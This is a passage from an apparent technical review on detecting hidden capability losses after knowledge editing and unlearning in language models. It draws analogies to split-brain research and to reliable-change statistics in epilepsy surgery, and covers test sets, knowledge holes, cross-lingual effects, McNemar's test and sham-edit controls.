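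Developers can compare two unlearning methods in the same way. They would first need to bring both to the same level of forgetting, because a method that removes less will usually do less damage.

### When another route hides the loss

The corpus callosum is the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop severe seizures from spreading. For decades the operation seemed to do patients very little harm. In 1936, for instance, the surgeon Walter Dandy reported little or no deficit in three patients after he cut the rear two-thirds of the band.

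The neuroscientist Roger Sperry doubted that a structure as large as the callosum could do so little. According to *A little history goes a long way*, cats and monkeys also behaved quite normally after the operation. Sperry's group therefore also cut the animals' optic chiasm, where fibres from the two eyes cross, so that each eye sent information to only one half of the brain. They could then train an animal using one eye and test it using the other. These experiments showed that the callosum passes information between the two halves. In *Some functional effects of sectioning the cerebral commissures in man*, Gazzaniga, Bogen and Sperry (1962) noted that this contrasted sharply with the apparent lack of deficits in people. Their early tests of a 48-year-old war veteran, whose callosum had recently been cut completely, tended to agree with the animal results.

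Researchers can test human patients without cutting the optic chiasm. The patient looks at a central point while a picture flashes to one side, too briefly for the eyes to move to it. A picture on the left reaches only the right half of the brain, which controls the left hand but, in most people, not speech.

| Where the picture appears | Half of the brain that sees it | Naming it aloud | Finding the object with the left hand |
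|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly, on the right | Left | Succeeds | Usually fails |
| Briefly, on the left | Right | Fails | Succeeds |
| In full view | Both | Succeeds | Succeeds |

An ordinary examination uses only the conditions in the bottom row. The patient can look around freely, so visual information about the object reaches both halves of the brain without the corpus callosum. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* lists seeming ordinary in social situations among the basic features of the condition, and adds that over time patients find other ways to share information between the two halves.

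Researchers dispute how complete the disconnection is, because one group has reported patients who could respond with either hand wherever the picture appeared. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* tested new patients one to six years after surgery and supports the classical view. People with a complete cut did well when the same half of the brain received the picture and gave the answer, and badly when one half received the picture and the other answered. One patient whose surgeon had spared only the splenium, the rear end of the callosum, showed no disconnection. This is a single case, but it suggests that a small remaining connection can perform much of the whole callosum's function.

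A loss often doesn't matter in daily life if the patient can always get round it. For a language model, whether a loss matters depends on how people use the model. A model that has lost some ordinary pharmacology may still pick the right drug from four options by ruling out the other three, or find it in a document the auditor has pasted into the prompt. A nurse who types the question without options or a document would get the wrong answer, so the auditor also needs to ask it without them.

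## Narrow losses found in edited and unlearned models

Since 2022, researchers have built finer tests for altered language models, first for edits to single facts and later for unlearning. Most of these tests cover material close to the removed knowledge, where damage tends to be greatest.

### The neighbours of an edited fact

In 2022, Meng and colleagues released the test set CounterFact alongside their editing method ROME. For each edit, it includes questions about neighbours, other subjects that share the original answer. If an edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, the model should still place Pike Place Market in Seattle. The model passes if it gives "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris".

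That test was too easy. A ROME edit acts on the key for "Space Needle", so a question about the market hardly triggers it because the tower isn't mentioned. The pass mark is also low. The model would still pass if the probability of "Seattle" fell from 90% to 10%, as long as "Paris" stayed below 10%.

*Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier et al., 2023) introduced CounterFact+, a harder version of the CounterFact test. It puts the edited statement before the question, as in "The Space Needle is in Paris. Pike Place Market is in". Editing methods that had looked precise did much worse on these prompts. An unedited model may also lean towards "Paris" after that first sentence, so the fair comparison is with the unedited model on the same prompt. The paper also compared the models' full next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which would register a drop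 in a token's probability from 90% to 10%.

Some answers ought to change after an edit, so an auditor who counts every changed answer as damage will overstate the loss. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits with six kinds of test. Four check whether the model updates facts that follow from the edit. If an edit moves the Space Needle to a French city, for example, the model should now place it in France. The other two check facts that should stay the same, such as the tower's height. Edited models often failed to update the consequences, and stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked better overall.

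These tests are now mainly of historical interest, but CounterFact's neighbour questions can still reveal damage from large numbers of edits. Suresh and Hariharan used them to find the 20-point fall in Llama 3 after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

### Harmless questions that mention the removed topic

The idea behind CounterFact+ also works for unlearning. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) gave unlearned models prompts that paired a question about the removed topic with a harmless one. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, one prompt combines a question about what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised with a question about the name of a kingdom in another series of novels. The score is the share of the original model's answer to the harmless question that reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer.

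Across five unlearning methods, the Harry Potter models scored 0.26 to 0.31 on the harmless question alone and 0.10 to 0.15 when it followed the other question. Scores also fell to a third or less in most of the models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge or facts about famous people.

Unlearning may not explain all of the fall. Hu and colleagues do not give the original model's score on the double questions, and an intact model may also answer more briefly or in different words when asked two things at once. Most of the models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge were also badly damaged in general. With four of the five methods, their answers to harmless questions asked on their own had a perplexity between 69 and 447, measured with the original model, compared with 1.4 for the original model's own answers. The Harry Potter results are better evidence of a narrow loss, because perplexity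 under the same four methods stayed near 2 even on the double questions.

Their other test avoids the double question. It replaces one wrong option in MMLU questions with a term from the unlearned texts. In one algebra question, the wrong answer "2" became "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. An option so out of place should make the question easier, if anything, but the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. The accuracy of models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB changed by less than 2 points.

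Hu and colleagues suggest that the other methods make the removed terms improbable, so the models are less likely to choose them. RMU instead pushes activations in a fixed direction when the model reads text like the forget set. A single term may trigger this and disrupt the model's processing of the rest of the question. An ordinary MMLU test would not reveal the problem unless its questions contained such terms.

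### What counts as a knowledge hole

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched more widely for lost knowledge. They define a knowledge hole as a prompt that meets four conditions:

- It is a valid, well-formed question.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

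The last condition separates collateral damage from the forgetting that the developer wanted.

They tested four methods on models with 7 billion weights. For RMU, they used the model that Li and colleagues had released after removing hazardous biology. They applied the other three to Mistral-7B-Instruct, using a forget set of 50 harmful samples on subjects such as drugs and weapons:

- GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set.
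- NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on the retain set.
- LLMU combines gradient ascent, ordinary training on the retain set, and training that pairs harmful prompts with irrelevant answers.

They stopped each of these three runs when a separate model no longer classed any of the answers as harmful.

To test neighbouring knowledge, they had a language model pick keywords from the forget set and write harmless questions around them. A text about mixing chemicals to make a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. They then removed invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer. This left 161 questions for the Mistral models but 105 of 1,000 for RMU, probably because its forget set came from biology papers full of harmless information. GPT-4o mini graded each answer from 1 to 10. Answers that scored 1 were usually incomplete or gibberish.

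### A generator trained to find failures

Keywords can only lead to questions near the forget set. To look further away, Ko and colleagues trained another model, Llama 2 7B, to write questions that a particular unlearned model would fail. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards whatever earns more. For a question $q$ and the unlearned model's answer $r$, the main part of the reward was

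$$J(q,r) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } q \text{ is not a valid question} \\ 10 & \text{if } q \text{ is valid and } r \text{ is gibberish} \\ c(q,r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c(q,r)$ runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse answers. The generator also earned bonuses for questions that differed from one another in wording and meaning, and lost reward if it drifted too far from a reference model. Without the bonuses, it could have found one question that worked and repeated it.

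The team ran the generator separately for each unlearned model and kept only questions that scored the full 10. They then removed invalid questions, near-duplicates and questions that overlapped with the forget set, which left 75 for RMU and 300 to 350 for each of the other methods. The table gives the share of answers that scored 1. MT-Bench is a general test of open-ended conversation, scored out of 10.

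| Method | Keyword questions failed | Generated questions failed | MT-Bench, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 6.70, 5.08 | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 6.70, 5.49 | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 6.70, 6.04 | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 7.26, 6.96 | 58.5%, 57.4% |

The RMU model failed 74 of the 75 questions (98.7%) that Ko and colleagues had kept because it had already failed them. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing from this rate about how often users would encounter such failures with ordinary questions, but it does show that the failures recur when someone repeats the questions. Unlearning is the likely cause, because the original models scored 1 on at most 1% of the same questions.

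The keyword questions give fairer rates because the team wrote them without looking at the unlearned models' answers. The original models did not score 1 on any of them. But the rates of 32 to 75% apply only to questions built around words from the forget set.

The generated questions also don't fully meet the definition, because the filters check that a question is valid and doesn't overlap with the forget set, but not that the original model answered it well. The original Mistral model averaged only about 6 out of 10 on the generated questions, compared with 7.3 on the keyword questions.

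RMU is the clearest case of a loss that general benchmarks missed. MMLU fell by about a point and MT-Bench by 0.3, but nearly half the keyword questions scored 1. The generated questions covered subjects close to the target, such as vaccines, viral genetics and diagnostics. When asked how virology relates to other sciences, the model produced disconnected fragments.

The damage from the other three methods was less selective. Their generated questions covered cooking, folklore and history. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model just repeated the word "here". An auditor would have noticed that something was wrong with LLMU from its 1.6-point drop on MT-Bench.

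A follow-up experiment strengthens the case for a hidden loss under LLMU. The main runs trained small added matrices, but this one changed all of the model's weights, with a lower learning rate and three random seeds. MT-Bench averaged 6.62, almost the original score, while 24% of answers to the keyword questions scored 1. Two other AI judges gave similar failure rates. But the damage differed greatly between runs, so tests of one run may be a poor guide to the next.

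Much of LLMU's damage came late in training. At step 600, the model still gave harmful answers to 4% of the forget-set prompts and failed only 0.6% of the keyword questions. By step 740, the harmful answers were gone, but the failure rate had risen to 38.5%. A developer who could accept the remaining 4%, or block it by other means, would have avoided most of the measured loss of neighbouring knowledge. Even at step 400, though, the generator could find questions that the model failed, so some gaps already existed.

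### Repairs that left new holes

The obvious way to repair a narrow loss is to train the model on the missing material. Ko and colleagues tried this on the LLMU model with the keyword questions and generated questions they had already found. After ordinary training, the model failed none of the keyword questions and 10.6% of the old generated ones, but it again gave harmful answers to 10% of the forget-set prompts. It also failed 65.5% of a new set of questions found by the generator. Training the model to match the original model's predictions fixed more of the old failures and left fewer new ones, but it brought back harmful answers on 90% of the forget-set prompts, which largely undid the removal.

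They also tried expanding the retain set with questions that the latest unlearned model had failed, then unlearning again from the original model. They did this three times. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but the failure rate on the keyword questions went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. On newly generated questions it never fell below 87%. The model still did very badly on 62% of the 600 generated questions that had gone into the first new retain set.

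The team describes this as an onion effect, in which each repair uncovers another layer of holes. The high rates on new generated questions are weak evidence for this, because the generator again selected for failure and may have found old holes it had missed. The jump from 8.1% to 65.2% is stronger evidence, because those questions stayed the same. The retain set may have contributed. The team kept it at 817 items, so the added questions displaced 700 of the original ones, which may have left other knowledge less protected. An auditor who approves a repair should therefore repeat the whole test battery, including the parts the model passed before.

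### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

Harmful and harmless requests often concern the same subject, such as encryption or chemical synthesis. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests unlearning in such cases with 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, where each pair has one harmful and one harmless use of the same concept. Kale and Harris trained models on all the texts, then had them unlearn the harmful half, with the harmless half as the retain set. This should protect the harmless uses much better than the keyword questions were protected in the tests of knowledge holes.

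An AI judge scored how harmful the answers to harmful questions were, and how helpful the answers to harmless ones were. Kale and Harris subtract the first score from the second to get what they call contextual separation. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Harm | Help | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then unlearned with gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
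| Then unlearned with SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then unlearned with UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then unlearned with RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained only on the harmless half | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

RMU achieved half the separation of the model that never saw the harmful texts. Only about half of that 0.31 gap came from lost helpfulness, since the RMU model was 0.15 less helpful and 0.16 more harmful. Gradient ascent removed most of the harm but also more than half the help. Auditors looking for collateral damage need to examine the help score separately, because more thorough removal alone can raise the separation score.

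Losses also depended on the model and the concept. In Qwen2.5 32B, RMU reduced the help score only from 0.71 to 0.66. In the smallest Qwen model, automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods, but in Llama it was among the three worst for all four. Developers therefore can't assume results for one model will hold for another.

The models learned much of their harmful behaviour from texts that Kale and Harris had just trained them on. Knowledge from a model's original training may be harder or easier to remove. One AI model wrote the harmful answers and another wrote the harmless ones, so the unlearning methods may have relied on differences in style. The dataset leaves out the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism.

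Whether an audit finds a loss depends on how answers are scored as well as which questions are asked. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) tests a new unlearning method on 519 held-out pairs from the same set and reports nearly 100% accuracy on the harmless questions. Accuracy here means how often a model complies instead of refusing, whether or not its answer is right. MMLU, a general exam, showed a large loss that this specialised test missed. With one version of the method, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B complied with 99.8% of the harmless questions, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 52.4% to 32.3%.

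### Models that also read images

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for knowledge holes in models that take pictures and text. The study used 6,128 unsafe examples as the forget set. It then tested the models with 800 prompts based on the structure of harmful answers, such as a list of steps, but requesting something harmless in the same form, such as a plan for an event.

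GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table compares LLaVA-1.5-7B's grades with its scores on three general tests: MM-Vet, which combines several visual skills; POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image; and VizWiz, which uses questions from blind people.

| Method | Harmful answers to unsafe prompts | MM-Vet | POPE | VizWiz | Grade on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
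| None (original model) | 65% | 23.8 | 84.7 | 39.6 | 7.17 |
| KL-Min (a form of gradient ascent) | 60% | 24.2 | 84.2 | 42.7 | 2.85 |
| PO (trains the model to say it doesn't know) | 5% | 23.4 | 82.6 | 29.1 | 3.96 |
| RMU | 0% | 25.3 | 84.5 | 31.7 | 1.47 |
| NPO | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

After RMU, two general scores held up while the grade on harmless prompts fell sharply. The third general score, VizWiz, fell by 8 points, so an auditor who ran all three tests would have had some warning. After KL-Min, all three tests failed to detect a large loss, although that method had removed almost none of the harmful behaviour.

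You et al. conclude that current methods systematically cause holes, regardless of the model, but their results are more mixed. NPO ruined the general scores too, so its damage was not hidden. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, KL-Min barely changed the grade (7.13 compared with 7.19), but it also failed to reduce harmful answers.

It is also unclear what the damaged models had lost. The harmless prompts require long, structured answers, while POPE requires only a yes or no. A model that could no longer write any long answer would produce much the same scores. To distinguish that from a loss specific to the borrowed structure, the team would need comparison prompts that require equally long answers without that structure.

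Their remedy shields the features that harmful answers share with ordinary text. In LLaVA, it removed all the harmful answers and kept the grade at 7.07. In Qwen, it preserved the grade, but harmful answers rose from 17% to 80%.

### Losses in one language

A model can lose a fact in one language and keep it in another. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested this with the multilingual model Aya-Expanse 8B. They translated the benchmark of 200 invented writers into ten languages and trained the model on every version. They then had it unlearn two of the writers in one language at a time and tested it in all ten.

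After a form of gradient ascent in Farsi, the average probability of correct answers about the other 198 writers fell from 0.94 to 0.70 in Farsi, but only from 0.98 to 0.92 in English. The general score for Farsi, called model utility, fell only from 0.43 to 0.42, even though it includes the Farsi probability.

The arithmetic explains why. Utility is the harmonic mean of six numbers, which depends mostly on the lowest of them. Let $S$ be the sum of the reciprocals of the other five. If those five didn't change, then

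$$\frac{6}{1/0.94 + S} = 0.43 \;\Rightarrow\; S \approx 12.9, \qquad \frac{6}{1/0.70 + 12.9} \approx 0.42$$

The score was designed to keep several good results from obscuring a bad one, but it failed to reveal a large fall in one of the good results.

NPO did less damage, lowering the same probability only to 0.91, but it also removed less. In Farsi, answers about the two removed writers kept a probability of 0.23, compared with nearly zero under gradient ascent, so the weaker removal may explain part of NPO's advantage.

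Unlearning something in one language can raise a model's perplexity most in another. Farashah and colleagues found this in four of the ten cases they tested, measuring perplexity on 500 ordinary sentences in each language. Unlearning in Hindi, for example, raised perplexity most in Farsi, and unlearning in English raised it most in Indonesian. These are absolute rises, which tend to be larger where perplexity was already high, so they don't prove that performance fell most in those languages in practice. In a separate experiment on removing national stereotypes, perplexity on Japanese text rose significantly whichever language the team used for unlearning. An auditor who tested only the language of the forget set would miss such effects.

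### Ordinary words in unrelated text

A forget set consists mostly of ordinary words. A model made to forget that John Doe is a carpenter should still be able to write "carpenter" elsewhere. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) checked whether unlearned models could still do this. They found words and word pieces from the invented writers' biographies in 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the probabilities that two models assigned to them. One model had unlearned the biographies with NPO, and the other had never seen them.

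The NPO model gave these tokens a probability 0.12 lower on average. It gave some of them a probability near zero where the other model gave a probability near one. Scholten and colleagues found no such shift in a model they had unlearned with their own method. However, they were promoting that method as a rival to NPO, and milder NPO settings might have done less harm.

Perplexity would probably catch damage this widespread. If a token's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.38, its loss rises by 0.27 nats, and if that happened to most tokens in a text, perplexity would rise by nearly a third. Tests that check only whether a model picks the right answer could still miss it. Auditors could also score a list of common words from the forget set in unrelated passages, which would take little extra work.

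### Which general scores missed the losses

The table shows each finer test next to the general scores that the researchers reported for the same model. Two of the studies reported no general scores.

| Kind of loss | Test that showed it | General score that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about neighbours, after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 | CounterFact neighbour questions: 89.5% to 69.0% | Accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall |
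| Exam questions containing a removed term, after RMU | Hu and colleagues put the term in a wrong option: 61.0% to 49.7% | The ordinary MMLU score, 61.0% |
| Harmless biology, after RMU | Keyword questions from Ko and colleagues: 45.7% failed, none before | MT-Bench, 7.26 to 6.96; MMLU, 58.5% to 57.4% |
| Harmless uses of a concept, after gradient ascent | Help score from Kale and Harris: 0.59 to 0.22 | None reported |
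| Structured answers in an image model, after RMU | Harmless prompts from You and colleagues: 7.17 to 1.47 | MM-Vet and POPE; VizWiz showed part of the loss |
| Retained facts in Farsi, after gradient ascent | Probability of correct answers in Farsi, from Farashah and colleagues: 0.94 to 0.70 | Model utility in Farsi, 0.43 to 0.42 |
| Ordinary words, after NPO | Token probabilities in Wikipedia text, from Scholten and colleagues: 0.12 lower on average | None reported |

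## Telling a real change from noise

Ko and colleagues found that one model failed nearly half of their harmless biology questions after unlearning with RMU. The original model had failed none of them, so the loss is clear without a statistical test. Most before-and-after differences are much smaller, and some appear even when the patient or model has lost nothing.

### Why scores move by themselves

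People who take a memory test twice rarely get the same score both times. They may have slept badly before one of the tests, or happened to find some of the words easy. Psychologists describe how repeatable a test is by its reliability, $r$, which is the correlation between people's first and second scores. A perfectly repeatable test would have a reliability of 1.

People also improve with practice. *The brief international cognitive assessment for multiple sclerosis (BICAMS)* reports on 243 healthy Italians who took the same forms of three short tests twice, three weeks apart. Their average score for learning a word list rose from 56.2 to 64.2, almost a full standard deviation, and their average scores on the other two tests also rose. A patient who scored 56 both before an operation and three weeks later might therefore have lost some ability.

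Huang, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting*, retested 25 healthy volunteers alongside patients with a narrowed neck artery. The volunteers improved on most tests, and their average for verbal memory rose from 49.7 to 53.8. After surgeons widened the artery, scans of 17 patients showed new areas of brain damage without obvious symptoms. These patients' verbal memory average went from 44.9 to 45.0. Since the volunteers improved, this nearly unchanged score could reflect a small loss, but the groups' gains did not differ significantly, so the difference could also be due to chance.

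### The reliable change index

A reliable change is a before-and-after difference larger than retesting without the intervention would plausibly produce. The usual measure is the reliable change index, or RCI, which corrects for both practice and imprecision:

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{(X_2 - X_1) - (M_2 - M_1)}{SE_D}, \qquad SE_D = \sqrt{2\,SEM^2}, \qquad SEM = SD\sqrt{1-r}$$

- $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the patient's scores before and after the operation.
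- $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the average scores of a comparison group on its first and second tests, so $M_2 - M_1$ is the expected practice gain.
- $SD$ is the standard deviation of the first scores, and $r$ is the reliability.
- $SEM$, the standard error of measurement, is the typical random error in one score.
- $SE_D$ is the typical random error in the difference between two scores, each of which has its own error.

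Take a test with a standard deviation of 10, a reliability of 0.8 and an expected practice gain of 3 points. The standard error of measurement is $10\sqrt{0.2}$, or 4.47, and $SE_D$ is 6.32. For a patient who falls from 50 to 42,

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{(42-50)-3}{6.32} = -1.74$$

This patient's index is below the usual cutoff of −1.645, so the patient has reliably declined. If nothing had changed, 5% of people would fall below that cutoff by chance. Without the practice correction, the index would be −8/6.32, or −1.27, and the psychologist would miss the decline.

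Researchers choose where to set the cutoff. In *Long‐term memory trajectories in seizure‐free patients following epilepsy surgery for hippocampal sclerosis*, Martins, Gomes and colleagues (2025) used 1.645 in either direction to limit false alarms, and noted that 1.28 is common in research. Huang and colleagues used 1.0. If nobody has changed, a cutoff of 1.645 wrongly classifies about 5% of people as having declined, compared with about 10% at 1.28 and 16% at 1.0.

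Martins and colleagues also show that the number of patients counted as worse depends heavily on the method. They followed 34 patients in Brazil after epilepsy surgery on the left side of the brain. One to four years later, 12 had become worse at learning a word list according to a simple rule, which counted anyone who dropped below the normal range or fell by more than one standard deviation. Only four had become worse according to the index. Some of the 12 may have started just above the bottom of the normal range, so that even a small drop put them below it.

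But the index probably also missed real losses. The average score of the 34 patients fell by 0.45 standard deviations, while the average of 20 patients who had right-sided surgery rose by 0.58. If only the four reliable decliners had changed, each would have had to fall by nearly four standard deviations to lower the average that much. Most likely many patients lost a little, and the test was too imprecise to detect the loss in any one of them.

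### Regression norms and the comparison group

The index subtracts the same practice gain from everyone. But someone with an unusually high first score probably had some luck and will tend to score lower next time, and someone with an unusually low score will tend to go up. Regression-based norms allow for this. They use the comparison group to predict each person's second score from the first, and often from age or education as well. The result is

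$$z = \frac{X_2 - \hat{X}_2}{SE_{\text{pred}}}, \qquad \hat{X}_2 = a + bX_1 + \dots$$

where $\hat{X}_2$ is the predicted second score, $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the comparison group, and $SE_{\text{pred}}$ is the typical size of the prediction error in that group.

Suppose the test from the example has an average of 50 and the same spread on both occasions. The prediction is then $53 + 0.8(X_1 - 50)$, with a typical error of 6. The table shows three patients who each lose 8 points.

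| Before | After | Predicted | RCI | Regression $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 62 | 69 | −1.74 | −1.17 |
| 50 | 42 | 53 | −1.74 | −1.83 |
| 30 | 22 | 37 | −1.74 | −2.50 |

The index treats all three alike. Regression norms clear the first patient and are most confident about the third.

Both methods need a group who took the tests twice without having the operation. Unoperated patients are better than healthy volunteers because seizures and epilepsy drugs also affect scores. *Determining reliable cognitive change following epilepsy surgery* used 35 unoperated adults with epilepsy, tested about six months apart. *Intellectual and memory outcome following pediatric epilepsy surgery using reliable change methods* used 63 unoperated children, tested about nine months apart, which was the average interval for children who had surgery.

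Researchers can check such norms on people who should not have changed. About 5% should be classed as declined, 90% as stable and 5% as improved. *Normative data and change scores on the CERAD Word List* reports this check for a memory test in healthy older adults. Immediate recall scores fitted these proportions, but slightly too many people were classed as declined on delayed recall.

Hospitals don't always have an unoperated group to compare with. Conradi, Behrens and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Cognitive Change and Quality of Life 12 Months After Epilepsy Surgery*, calculated both kinds of norm for a German test battery from 47 patients in Frankfurt who all had temporal lobe surgery between the two tests. They wanted the norms to allow for the general effects of brain surgery and continued drug treatment. To try to keep the specific harm to memory out of the norms, they based those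 for remembering words only on the 24 patients whose surgery was on the side not dominant for language, and those for remembering figures on the other 23.

But for attention and language, the norms came from all 47. If surgery usually makes patients a little worse at these, the norms include that loss, so a patient with a typical loss looks unchanged.

The Frankfurt data also show how imprecise a single test can be. The word-list learning test had a reliability of only 0.46. By the formula above, a patient who started at the average score of 54 words, totaled over five attempts, would have to recall at least 16 fewer for the decline to count as reliable. The two kinds of norm agreed only moderately on average. Still, the declines they identified seem to have mattered to patients. The odds of reporting a better quality of life were about a tenth as high for patients whose verbal memory declined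 as for those whose memory did not.

Many researchers use neither method. *A systematic survey of the measures used to identify postoperative changes* (Puntambekar, Koepp and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 studies of language after temporal lobe surgery for epilepsy. Of these, 43% used the index or regression norms, while 33% used absolute scores, simple subtraction or group averages. A Finnish study that defined decline as a fall of more than one standard deviation found naming decline in up to 7% of patients. An Italian study that used the index found it in 41%. These two studies also used different naming tests on different patients, so we don't know how much of the gap is due to the method.

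### Forty tests and two false alarms

A long battery creates another problem. If a patient has lost nothing and takes 40 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms is 40 × 0.05 = 2. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} = 0.87$$

Healthy people often get a low score or two when they take several tests. *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery* found that about 16% of children who took five tests scored in the lowest 5% on at least one. If the scores were independent, the figure would have been 23%. It is lower because abilities are correlated, so low scores tend to fall on the same children. With about 25 tests, roughly three-quarters of healthy adults score more than one standard deviation below average on at least two.

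Comparing patients with their own earlier scores rules out lifelong weaknesses as the explanation for low scores, but each comparison can still produce a false alarm. One safeguard is to check whether more people changed than chance predicts. *Cognitive Outcomes After Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation for the Treatment of Late-Life Depression* reports this check for a trial of magnetic brain stimulation. About a quarter of the participants reliably improved on at least one test, but on most tests the share who improved was within the 5% expected by chance. The exception was learning a word list, on which 20% improved.

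### Putting the same questions to both models

A language model has no practice effect of the human kind, because answering questions doesn't change its weights, but its scores are still not perfectly repeatable. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) put about 25,000 benchmark questions to Llama 3.1 8B and then repeated the identical test. The score changed on 1.3% of the questions, and on 2.4 to 2.8% with different hardware or software, though overall accuracy barely changed. They attribute these differences to tiny rounding errors, which can add up until the model picks a different word.

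An auditor should give both versions of a model the same questions and compare them one question at a time. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which version is better. What matters is $b$, the number of answers that went from right to wrong, and $c$, the number that went from wrong to right. If the removal did no net harm, each changed answer is equally likely to have gone either way, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at least $b$ losses among the $b+c$ changes is then

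$$p = \frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}} \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}$$

This is the exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Accuracy falls by 10 points in both rows of the following table.

| Questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | $p$ | Plausible change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 26 | 6 | 0.0003 | Loss of 5 to 15 points |
| 50 | 7 | 2 | 0.09 | From a gain of 1 point to a loss of 21 |

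The first result is a clear loss, but the second is inconclusive because it is consistent with both no damage and a one-fifth drop in the model's score.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, in a typical comparison, treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would make the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large. They also object to counting answer flips without separating right-to-wrong from wrong-to-right, because some answers flip even when the model is unchanged.

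McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about one virus are not, because losing a single fact could make the model miss all ten. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) supplements the test with confidence intervals computed by resampling whole targets, which keeps all the questions about a target together.

The scoring method also has to work for both versions of the model. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the program that picked the final answer out of a model's responses to school mathematics problems, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same responses. If unlearning changes how a model lays out its answers, its score could fall sharply even though its mathematical skill hasn't. An auditor can guard against this by reading a sample of the answers that changed.

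Kübler and colleagues propose three ways of combining several benchmarks into one decision. Pooling all the questions works best when the damage is spread evenly. The max drop test is most useful for a narrow deficit. It takes the benchmark with the most significant fall and computes how often coin tosses alone would produce a fall at least that significant on any of the benchmarks. Fisher's method, which combines the separate $p$-values, is a compromise between the two. When they tested a version of Llama with its weights rounded to 8 bits, overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points. The pooled test showed no significant change ($p = 0.21$), but the max drop test gave $p = 0.014$. That could be a real loss on one benchmark or a false alarm, because they ran three tests on each of more than a dozen altered models.

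They also suggest saving time by dropping questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong when it answers with some added randomness, but this would be risky in an audit of capability removal. It nearly halved a large benchmark and kept most of the questions whose answers compression later changed. However, compression mostly changes answers the model was unsure of. Removing a body of knowledge can destroy answers it was sure of, and this shortcut would discard those questions.

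### Sham edits

A significant result on McNemar's test shows that the model got worse, but not why. The removal method might do the same damage whatever it removes. To find out, a developer can make a sham edit as a control, applying the same procedure to an unrelated target. If the real edit removes hazardous virology, the sham might remove the history of a medieval kingdom, with the same settings and a forget set of the same size. Any drop in the model's performance on ordinary virology after the sham edit comes from the procedure itself.

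Sham edits serve the same purpose as unoperated patients in surgical norms. They are even more like the Frankfurt comparison group, whose members had surgery on the other side of the brain.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, used several controls of this kind. Anand edited 1,000 facts in Qwen2.5 7B and then tested the model on unedited facts. Each question came with a passage that either agreed with the model's remembered answer or contradicted it, and Anand measured how strongly the model preferred the passage's answer to its own. This preference varied widely from fact to fact in the original model but much less after editing. The model's confidence also became a worse guide to whether its choice was right.

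| Run on Qwen2.5 7B | Spread of preferences, compared with the original | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No edit, tested again | 1.00 | 62.75% |
| Random noise, same size as an edit | 0.98 | 62.50% |
| Gently tuned LoRA, 1,000 edits | 0.64 | 62.75% |
| MEMIT, 1,000 edits | 0.62 | 60.50% |

LoRA trains small added matrices, and MEMIT is a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once. The unedited run shows that the testing did not cause the effect, and the noise run shows that just disturbing the weights by the same amount as the edit did not cause it either.

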